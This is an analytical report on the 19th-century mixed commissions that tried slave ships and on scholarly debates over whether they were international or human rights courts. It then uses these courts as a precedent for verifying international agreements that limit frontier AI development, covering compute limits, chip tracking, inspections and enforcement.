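Haslam wants the courts to have a place in legal history, but she worries that an origin story about judges liberating slaves leaves out captives who freed themselves. The people on the *Activo* and the *Perpetuo Defensor*, for example, got ashore by rising against their captors and kept their freedom in spite of the court's orders. She also gives the judges some credit. Edward Fitzgerald persuaded the parties not to send back the captives from the *Sinceridade*, partly because he feared they would starve after the ship had used up most of its provisions.

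### Race, empire and the economic order

*Freedom at sea* (Nesiah, 2019) starts with another group of captives who freed themselves. In 1839, 53 Africans whom slave dealers had sold in Havana took over a Spanish schooner, the *Amistad*, killed its captain and tried to sail home. They reached the United States instead, where the Supreme Court declared them free in 1841. Former president John Quincy Adams argued their case. He told the judges that he had deliberately avoided arguing from first principles of liberty, and he relied instead on the laws and treaties of Britain, Spain and the United States.

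Nesiah thinks this was good advocacy but a poor sort of freedom, because it depended on the permission of the states that had built the slave system. She sees the same defect in the mixed commissions. Britain and other colonial powers appointed the judges, and the Vienna declaration moves quickly from the principles of humanity to the "Powers possessing colonies". Her example is prize money, which governments paid to encourage people to stop slave ships. The Africans on the *Amistad* had stopped one at great risk to themselves, yet no court would have considered paying them.

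She argues on economic grounds that abolishing the trade fitted the needs of an expanding empire. Suppressing the trade gave Britain a respectable reason to police the oceans, while slavery on land continued to supply its factories. Cuban sugar depended on new captives from Africa, but the cotton that went to Manchester did not, because the enslaved population in the United States was growing and planters there could do without the Atlantic trade.

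This does more to explain how Britain could afford its policy than why Britain chose it. Martinez cites an estimate that the direct costs of suppression between 1816 and 1862 roughly equalled all the profits Britain had made from the slave trade between 1761 and 1807. A government looking only for profit would probably not have spent so much. But Nesiah's criticism could hold even if the abolitionists were sincere, because Britain could want to end the trade and still send freed people to work for its own planters, as it did with captives from Cuba and Brazil.

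A related essay, *The Law of Humanity Has a Canon* (2020), argues that lawyers can tell this history as a triumph of humanity only by leaving race out of it. It says the mixed tribunals prosecuted slave traders, which they had no power to do. The correct facts help its argument, because the slavers' crews usually went free, while the Africans they had carried went into apprenticeships that many had not chosen.

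### A prize court with foreign members

Nesiah also describes the courts as an adaptation of prize law, the law under which navies captured enemy ships in wartime. This may be the simplest alternative to Martinez's description, and much about the courts supports it. They followed Admiralty procedure, dealt mostly with the Royal Navy's captures and had power over ships but not over traders. Every case began with a naval officer who hoped to be paid, not with a complaint from a captive. After 1839 Britain's own vice-admiralty courts could do most of the same work.

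The difficulty with this reading is the foreign judge. An ordinary prize court belongs to the captor's country, and the owner's government has no say in the judgment. In a mixed commission, the owner's government was entitled to take part in the judgment, and the court could do only what that government had consented to.

The judges took instructions from their governments, so they were not independent by modern standards, but a court can be international without independent judges. Governments also chose members of the Jay Treaty commissions, which historians routinely treat as the beginning of modern international adjudication. The legal scholars Eric Posner and John Yoo even argue that international tribunals work better when the judges depend on the states that appoint them.

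Martinez finds that the mixed commissions only partly fit that theory. Their judges were dependent, but the courts were permanent, and the governments had accepted their authority before any dispute arose. She also thinks legal argument constrained the judges, since British judges sometimes released slave ships and foreign judges often voted to condemn them.

She also does not think British power disqualifies the courts. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had no police force either, and NATO troops arrested many of the people it had charged. But she concedes that a powerful state can easily move from supporting an international court to abusing it. Britain came close to doing so at Freetown because Brazil's seats were empty, though no one broke the rules.

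### The constitutional objection in Washington

The American government refused to join these courts because of their international character. Britain first approached the United States in 1818, and over the next six years members of President James Monroe's Cabinet argued that the courts would be unconstitutional. Attorney General William Wirt was the main advocate of this view, and Secretary of State John Quincy Adams presented it to the British.

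Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power of the United States to the Supreme Court and to lower courts that Congress creates. The mixed commissions would have sat partly abroad, without juries, and with foreign judges whom Congress could not impeach and whose decisions the Supreme Court could not review. Kontorovich begins his article on the subject by quoting an American statement from the period that a court with power to try the guilty also decides the fate of the innocent.

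The United States and Britain signed a treaty in 1824, but it left out the mixed courts and sent each ship to the courts of its own country. The Senate amended it, partly to keep British patrols away from the American coast, and Britain refused the changes. The United States did not accept mixed courts until the treaty of 1862.

Kontorovich (2009), in *The Constitutionality of International Courts*, uses this episode to argue that the United States could not lawfully join the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. The country had taken part in arbitrations since the Jay Treaty without much constitutional difficulty, but he argues that the slave trade courts were different because they were in effect criminal courts, since condemning a ship meant deciding that its owner and crew were to blame. His *Three International Courts and Their Constitutional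 Problems* (2014) adds a second occasion, nearly a century after the first, on which the United States considered an international court and found it deficient.

Martinez (2011), in *International Courts and the U.S. Constitution*, rejects his reading of the episode. She argues that the courts were civil because they confiscated ships and did not punish people. American courts also confiscated slave ships without a jury, as any competent American lawyer knew by the 1820s. She clearly has the better argument on this point.

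Martinez also doubts that the constitutional objection was the real obstacle. Americans hated the right of search because British officers had used searches to force sailors from American ships into the Royal Navy, one of the grievances behind the War of 1812. The constitutional arguments appeared mostly in private meetings and diplomatic letters, and no court ever tested them. But she does not think the ministers were consciously insincere, and people can object on legal grounds to something they also dislike for political reasons.

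Her main argument is that the law of nations changed. Monroe's ministers believed that it permitted the slave trade and that two countries could not change it by themselves. An American slaver would therefore have been breaking only American law, and the government would have been letting foreign judges enforce that law. By 1862, she argues, the law of nations prohibited the trade, and nobody raised a serious constitutional objection. If she is right, the episode suggests that the Constitution allows the United States to join a court that enforces widely accepted international law, and it gives little support to a general rule against international courts.

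Martinez's reply, however, weakens her human rights thesis. If the mixed commissions were too unlike a criminal court for us to learn much from them about joining the International Criminal Court, they were also a weak forerunner of Nuremberg, where individuals stood trial for what they had done to other people.

The American objection also counts against calling the commissions prize courts. The objection was that the commissions would exercise the judicial power of the United States, which no one could have said of a British prize court. It made sense only because an American judge would have sat on the commissions and the American government would have shared in their authority.

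### Which description fits

The evidence best supports calling the mixed commissions international tribunals, since each acted under the shared authority of two states. They were probably the first standing courts of this kind. They took their procedure and incentives from prize law, and the commissions worked much like British prize courts in the years when British judges sat alone.

Whether they were also human rights courts depends partly on the definition. Martinez uses an institutional one. She asks whether states used international law to protect people who were not their own nationals, and whether a popular movement pushed them to do it. The mixed commissions meet that test, but not a stricter one under which a human rights court decides whether somebody has violated a person's rights. The stricter test is better here because it explains what the judges did when the treaty conflicted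 with the captives' interests. A court bound to protect the captives' own right to freedom could not have ordered them back to the *Maria da Gloria*.

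## The courts as a precedent for verifying AI agreements

For half a century, the mixed commissions dealt with a problem that any international limit on AI would also raise. When one government suspected that people under another's authority were breaking an agreement, somebody had to find evidence, judge it and act on the result. Researchers on AI agreements call the first part of this work verification, meaning how one party checks that another is keeping its promises.

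These researchers take most of their precedents from arms control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys nuclear treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Biological Weapons Convention and agreements on climate and the ozone layer. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews security agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

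Two draft treaties against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up a larger international agency. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows that governments can adopt a mechanism but does not guarantee that it will work. Neither draft lists the slave trade courts among its precedents, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

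The mixed commissions are a useful precedent to add to nuclear arms control because they dealt with private merchants, while nuclear arms control mainly limited weapons that governments owned. Some governments wanted to stop these merchants and others protected them, and governments could treat an AI company in either way.

### Acting on preparations

The equipment clause let a court condemn a ship before its crew had taken any captives aboard. Most proposals for AI agreements would also intervene early, by controlling the resources a developer needs. Their usual measure is training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty with a compute threshold.

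Nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained, so the draft from If Anyone Builds It relies on computing resources as "an available proxy". Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would need none. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

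A naval officer could recognise a slave deck as soon as he went below, but an inspector in a data centre can learn little about what the chips are computing by looking at them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would therefore begin by tracking the chips from the factory onwards. They think this is more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because several small data centres can train a model together.

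The next step is to check what the chips have been doing. In a method called compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, and inspectors test the entries, for example by running some of the same programs again. The operator then shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden training run. Suppose that a data centre has *N* chips, that each can perform *r* operations a day, and that inspectors have accounted for a share *u* of the chips' time over *T* days. Then:

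largest possible hidden run = (1 − *u*) × *N* × *r* × *T*

The If Anyone Builds It draft estimates that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. That is about 11,700 days' work for one chip, so a data centre with 10,000 of them could do it in little more than a day. To rule out a hidden run of that size over 90 days, inspectors would have to account for almost 99 per cent of the chips' time. A limit of 10²⁶ would be far easier to check, because the whole data centre would need 117 days to reach it, longer than the 90-day period. A lower limit covers more projects but leaves inspectors much less room for error.

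*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, inspectors have to confirm that the chips did what the operator reported and that the resulting model has the required properties. For undeclared uses, they have to rule out spare capacity in known data centres and hidden stocks of chips.

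Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence that could do this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

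Their analysis also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s working for three months could perform nearly forty times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A method that reliably detected projects of that size might still miss a run that broke the limit.

### Chips are more like the ship than the shackles

Even perfect information about chips would prove less than a slaver's fittings did. The value of any suspicious item depends on how many innocent people also have it:

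odds of a breach after finding the item = odds before × (share of violators who have it ÷ share of lawful users who have it)

Nearly every slaver had a slave deck or the planks for one, and very few palm oil traders did, so finding either greatly raised the odds that a ship was a slaver. Nearly every developer who broke a compute limit would have a large cluster of AI chips, but so would every company that runs a popular chatbot, so finding a cluster would hardly change the odds that a developer had broken the limit. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University) makes the same point by comparing AI chips with sarin, a chemical weapon that has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

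The closest equivalent to a slave deck may be the wiring between chips. With 2025 methods, training a large model required chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one did. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting operators connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers but would make it inefficient for the groups to train a model together. If an agreement required this arrangement, an inspector who found fast outside links would have real evidence of a forbidden purpose.

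Scher and colleagues also include a legal presumption like the one in the equipment clause. Under their draft, AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The owner of an equipped ship could rebut the presumption in court by proving that he needed each item for a lawful voyage, but an AI developer would have to get an exemption in advance, such as for a medical system or a self-driving car. The nearest equivalent to such an exemption in the slave trade treaties was the customs certificate that let a palm oil trader carry extra casks.

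The stricter rule makes sense if the training itself could be catastrophic, since a hearing afterwards would come too late. But it depends heavily on where the limit is set, and compute is an unreliable measure of danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a limit of 10²⁵ would have missed it. They could give confident estimates for only some models because developers publish too little data, which suggests that outsiders cannot judge compliance well without access.

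The right limit also changes over time. Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by *g* every year. After *t* years, a developer who keeps to a fixed limit of *L* operations can build what would once have taken:

*L* × *g*ᵗ operations

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that *g* is about 3. At that rate, after just over four years, a limit of 10²⁴ would allow models as capable as those that needed 10²⁶ at the start. If *g* were 6, this would take about two and a half years. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, a far more intrusive restriction than anything in the slave trade treaties. Slavers disguised some of their equipment, such as boilers they could enlarge later, but they never found a way to reduce the water needed to carry hundreds of people by a factor of 100.

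Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may be able to prove a developer followed a technical rule without knowing whether the rule achieves its purpose. The equipment clause mostly avoided this problem because a ship fitted out to carry captives was very likely to be used for that.

### Who inspects

Under the slave trade treaties, each navy searched the other country's merchant ships. Countries that make bilateral agreements have usually continued to inspect each other. For a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. International bodies supplied the inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time in bilateral treaties and 47.4 per cent of the time in multilateral ones.

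They attribute the difference to the number of countries involved. Two governments can arrange visits to each other's sites, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. A government also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. They therefore recommend a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty.

The percentages record what treaties provided for, so they do not show which type of inspection worked better. Several of the best-known bilateral treaties in the database were between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the 95 per cent figure may partly reflect how those two rivals preferred to deal with each other. The mixed commissions are useful further evidence because different countries made the same choice in a different century.

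The courts also show how one-sided mutual inspection can be, since the Royal Navy made nearly all the captures. Inspection under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was much more equal. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The United States and China could both afford to send inspectors to each other's data centres, but a smaller country might have the right to inspect and no one qualified to do it.

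The difference in pay could make this worse. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the main nuclear and chemical agencies earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Britain had similar trouble finding people willing to risk their lives at Freetown, so it paid its judges well.

States also gather evidence remotely, using satellites, signals intelligence and similar tools that arms control treaties call "national technical means". The Uppsala database contains ten clauses that protect these tools from interference and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Scher and colleagues include both rules in their proposed agreement. Under it, the United States and China would each run their own verification programme, and a shared technical body would have to give both countries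 everything it learned.

Sharing information in this way would avoid a weakness of the Freetown courts, where both judges relied on a British registrar's summaries of the evidence. AI inspectors could face a similar problem. To check an operator's register by rerunning its programs, they need computers that neither side can tamper with and that will not leak the operator's secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". If the only suitable data centre belonged to one of the two countries, the other would have as much reason to be suspicious as a Brazilian judge reading the registrar's summaries.

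Informers helped expose slave ships, and they could help expose breaches of an AI agreement. Juan Manuel Besamillas was imprisoned in Cuba for reporting his own slave ship, even though the government had promised him a pardon. Another promise from the same government would not have helped him much. Both draft AI treaties would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and also require member states to offer them and their families asylum. Asylum is the better protection when a whistleblower's own government is hiding the breach. The drafts do not promise rewards, because governments might see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

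### Who decides when the two sides disagree

Drawing lots for an arbitrator let a mixed commission reach a decision even when one state's judge opposed every condemnation. The draft AI agreements would make it easier for a powerful state to block a decision.

Both drafts provide for challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects another of a breach. The suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours and accept up to 20 visits a year. But under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both approve every challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. They could still jointly approve inspections of a third country, but the procedure would be weakest between the two governments that have most reason to distrust each other.

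In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a council of 15 would decide by majority. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have seats, and the other ten would be elected. No single government would have a veto, though one with seven reliable allies could still stop an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power is protecting the suspect. They propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

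Drawing lots would be another way around a veto. Suppose that the accused government always objects and that a fair draw settles each request. After *n* separate requests:

chance of at least one inspection = 1 − (½)ⁿ

A single request would succeed half the time, and three would give an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one inspection. A government might accept drawing lots over inspections, because if it lost, it would only have to admit inspectors it had already approved. It would be far less willing to draw lots over whether it had broken the agreement, since losing could bring sanctions or an attack. Spain and Portugal had many ships before the courts and could hope that wins and losses would balance out. The United States and China might have only one serious dispute, over a site more important to them than any ship.

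A state could also refuse to open the site. Baker and colleagues point out that other parties could treat the refusal as a sign of a breach, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The Palmerston Act, based on similar reasoning, let British courts condemn a slave ship whose master could not prove its right to a flag.

The rules for absences could matter as much as the rules for voting. When one judge was absent at Freetown, the other carried on alone, so Britain gained whenever Brazil left its seat empty. Scher and colleagues choose the opposite rule for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either country could therefore halt lawful training in the other by recalling its inspectors.

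Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a developer could go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days. The agency could extend this period as often as it liked, although the country concerned could appeal against excessive delay. This would protect developers from an agency that never answered, but it would give them an advantage if the agency was short of staff. Brazil's foreign minister was complaining about missing judges by 1831, and a treaty that named substitutes in advance would have met much of his complaint. An AI agreement could likewise name substitute inspectors from neutral countries in advance.

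### Acting without a judge

Britain twice bypassed its partners and tried their ships in its own courts. Both AI drafts also provide for states to act alone, within limits. They authorise "protective actions" against anyone who is developing superintelligence or is about to. These could include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres. A state would normally have to try sanctions and other peaceful measures first. It would also have to publish its reasons, keep its action proportionate and stop once the threat was over. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

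A British captor had to bring the ship before a judge and risked paying damages if he had seized it unlawfully. Under both drafts, the council would review a protective action only afterward, and neither draft's article on such actions provides compensation for a mistake. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both agree to council decisions, so either could presumably block a finding against itself.

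A state that had to pay for its mistakes would have a stronger reason to check its evidence first, though money would not undo an attack on the wrong data centre. The 1842 treaty with Portugal removed much of this incentive to check by denying compensation to the owner of any ship with suspicious equipment. A similar rule for AI would be riskier, because many lawful businesses have large numbers of chips.

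The drafts set much shorter deadlines than the slave trade treaties. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and the Freetown court took 128 days over the *Perpetuo Defensor*. Scher and colleagues hope that fast answers will persuade states to wait for a ruling before attacking. This is a sensible aim, but if either power can block the procedure, its speed may only lead them to act unilaterally sooner.

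### American flags and rented chips

Slavers used the American flag because the United States had not granted Britain a right of search. An AI developer could get a similar advantage by renting chips in a country outside the agreement, without moving any staff. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their rules on restricted research would make each of the three governments responsible for the part that took place on its territory.

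The judges in the *Eliza Davidson* case faced an early version of this problem and treated the Havana merchant who controlled the American brig as its owner. An AI agreement could likewise apply to whoever controls a training run, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them.

Another approach is to restrict the supply of chips. The United States has done this on its own, with export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment that cover dozens of countries, according to Scher and colleagues. Because they are unilateral, these controls resemble the Palmerston Act more than the mixed commissions, though they regulate the supply of American technology rather than authorize the seizure of foreign ships.

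Export controls may also work better against AI developers than flag rules did against slavers. Shipyards in many countries could build a ship suitable for the slave trade. In 2025, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made all of the machines that print their finest patterns. If the governments with authority over these companies joined an agreement, a country outside it would struggle to replace its chips. This advantage could fade, since China was already building its own supply chain, and export controls would not affect chips already sold.

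Both draft treaties would stop members from selling AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would be watching. The If Anyone Builds It draft notes that members could ban these rentals too if necessary.

The same restrictions would give governments a reason to join. Members could keep making and using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would lose access to them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a related offer, which the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes as access to nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Britain had paid Spain £400,000, which Spain kept however badly it enforced the ban. Continued access to chips would be a better incentive than a single payment because a country could lose it by breaking the agreement.

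### More than one great power

The most important difference between the slave trade courts and AI agreements is that Britain had by far the strongest navy in the world. Its partners in the 1820s could delay or obstruct, but none could have stopped the Royal Navy by force. When Portugal and Brazil refused stronger treaties, Britain seized their ships anyway, and neither went to war.

No country has that kind of power over AI. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and assumes that neither country could shut down the other's AI development. On that assumption, states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Britain's relations with the United States are therefore a better guide than its relations with Portugal or Brazil. Britain could not safely force the Americans to accept searches. They agreed only in 1862, when the Civil War gave them a reason to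 want British goodwill.

On this evidence, a rival of equal strength joins when it has its own reasons to, and other countries can do little to hurry it. Such a rival would also be better able to protect its interests than Brazil was. The United States and China would each have the staff to fill their seats on a joint body, and each could respond if the other abused its position. An agreement between them might therefore be harder to reach than the treaties of 1817 but operate more fairly.

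### Lawful uses and copied software

By 1830 Spain, the Netherlands and Brazil had agreed to ban the slave trade completely. Stopping slavers sacrificed nothing of value, although a court that wrongly condemned an honest merchant's ship did him an injustice. AI, by contrast, has many benefits. Even the strict agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing models, but they accept that it would mean giving up some valuable new ones.

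An AI limit set as a number of operations would resemble the convention of 1817 with Portugal, which allowed the slave trade to continue south of the equator. The equator was easy to define, as a number of operations is, but it had little to do with the harm the convention was meant to reduce. The captives on the *Maria da Gloria* went back to slavery because a warship had found them on the wrong side of the line. Similarly, a developer who stayed just below 10²⁴ operations could legally build something dangerous, while a harmless project just above that number would be illegal.

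Lawful businesses would also have more to lose from an inspection than merchant shipowners did. A boarding party might delay a voyage, but it was unlikely to learn anything that could ruin the owner. An inspector with access to a company's models, data and code could take military secrets or trade secrets worth billions of dollars. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose such information, slow innovation and concentrate power in the hands of the inspectors. Much of the technology they describe is designed to answer an inspector's question without revealing anything else.

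Software also differs from a ship in that a model can be in many places at once. The Spanish treaty of 1835 required condemned slave ships to be broken up, after which they could never sail again. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the If Anyone Builds It draft. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so the draft does not expect governments to be able to stop people from using them. It aims only to prevent large modifications.

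This affects how many breaches an agreement can afford to miss. The courts and navies caught perhaps one slave ship in five, and each capture helped people even though most of the trade continued. If one successful training run could cause a worldwide catastrophe, as the drafters of both AI treaties fear, a partial success would be worth much less. Suppose that inspectors catch each secret project with probability *q*, and that there are *n* independent projects:

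chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − *q*ⁿ

Inspectors who caught nine projects in ten would have about a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one out of five. If they caught only one in five, the capture rate for the slave trade, they would almost certainly miss at least one. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which could greatly reduce the number of attempts. It also applies only to the most extreme danger. If an agreement required companies to test their models before release, for example, inspectors could miss some breaches and still make the world safer.

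### How quickly the rules can change

The treaties of 1817 protected slave ships that had no captives aboard. Slavers exploited this loophole until Spain closed it 18 years later and Portugal after 25. It took that long because each change needed a new treaty with a reluctant government.

AI changes too quickly for an agreement to update its rules slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which have stayed largely the same since 1997, with AI capabilities, which change over periods of six to 24 months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an 18-month delay in lowering the compute limit would let developers do about five times as much with the same number of operations.

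Both drafts would let the head of the technical body change the limits at once in an emergency. The change would last 30 days, after which the council would have to approve it. This is a great improvement on the slave trade treaties, but under the version by Scher and colleagues the United States or China could still veto a permanent change. Either could therefore keep open a loophole that its companies were profiting from, as Portugal did for years. The majority vote in the If Anyone Builds It draft would make that harder, though the great powers may be less willing to join a body that can outvote them.

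An agreement also needs rules for how it ends. When the courts with Brazil lapsed in 1845, the ban on the trade and the article that called it piracy remained in force, and the two governments disagreed about what Britain could still do. Finke found that none of the modern treaties he surveyed set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most cover only how a single state may leave. He recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed first period, with a right to withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. After that period, a new organisation would set the conditions for developing AI safely.

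Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre had taken. This would give the other parties some time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Brazil gave one day's notice that the right of search would end, although its treaty had fixed the date years before. Britain then took almost five months to pass the Aberdeen Act.
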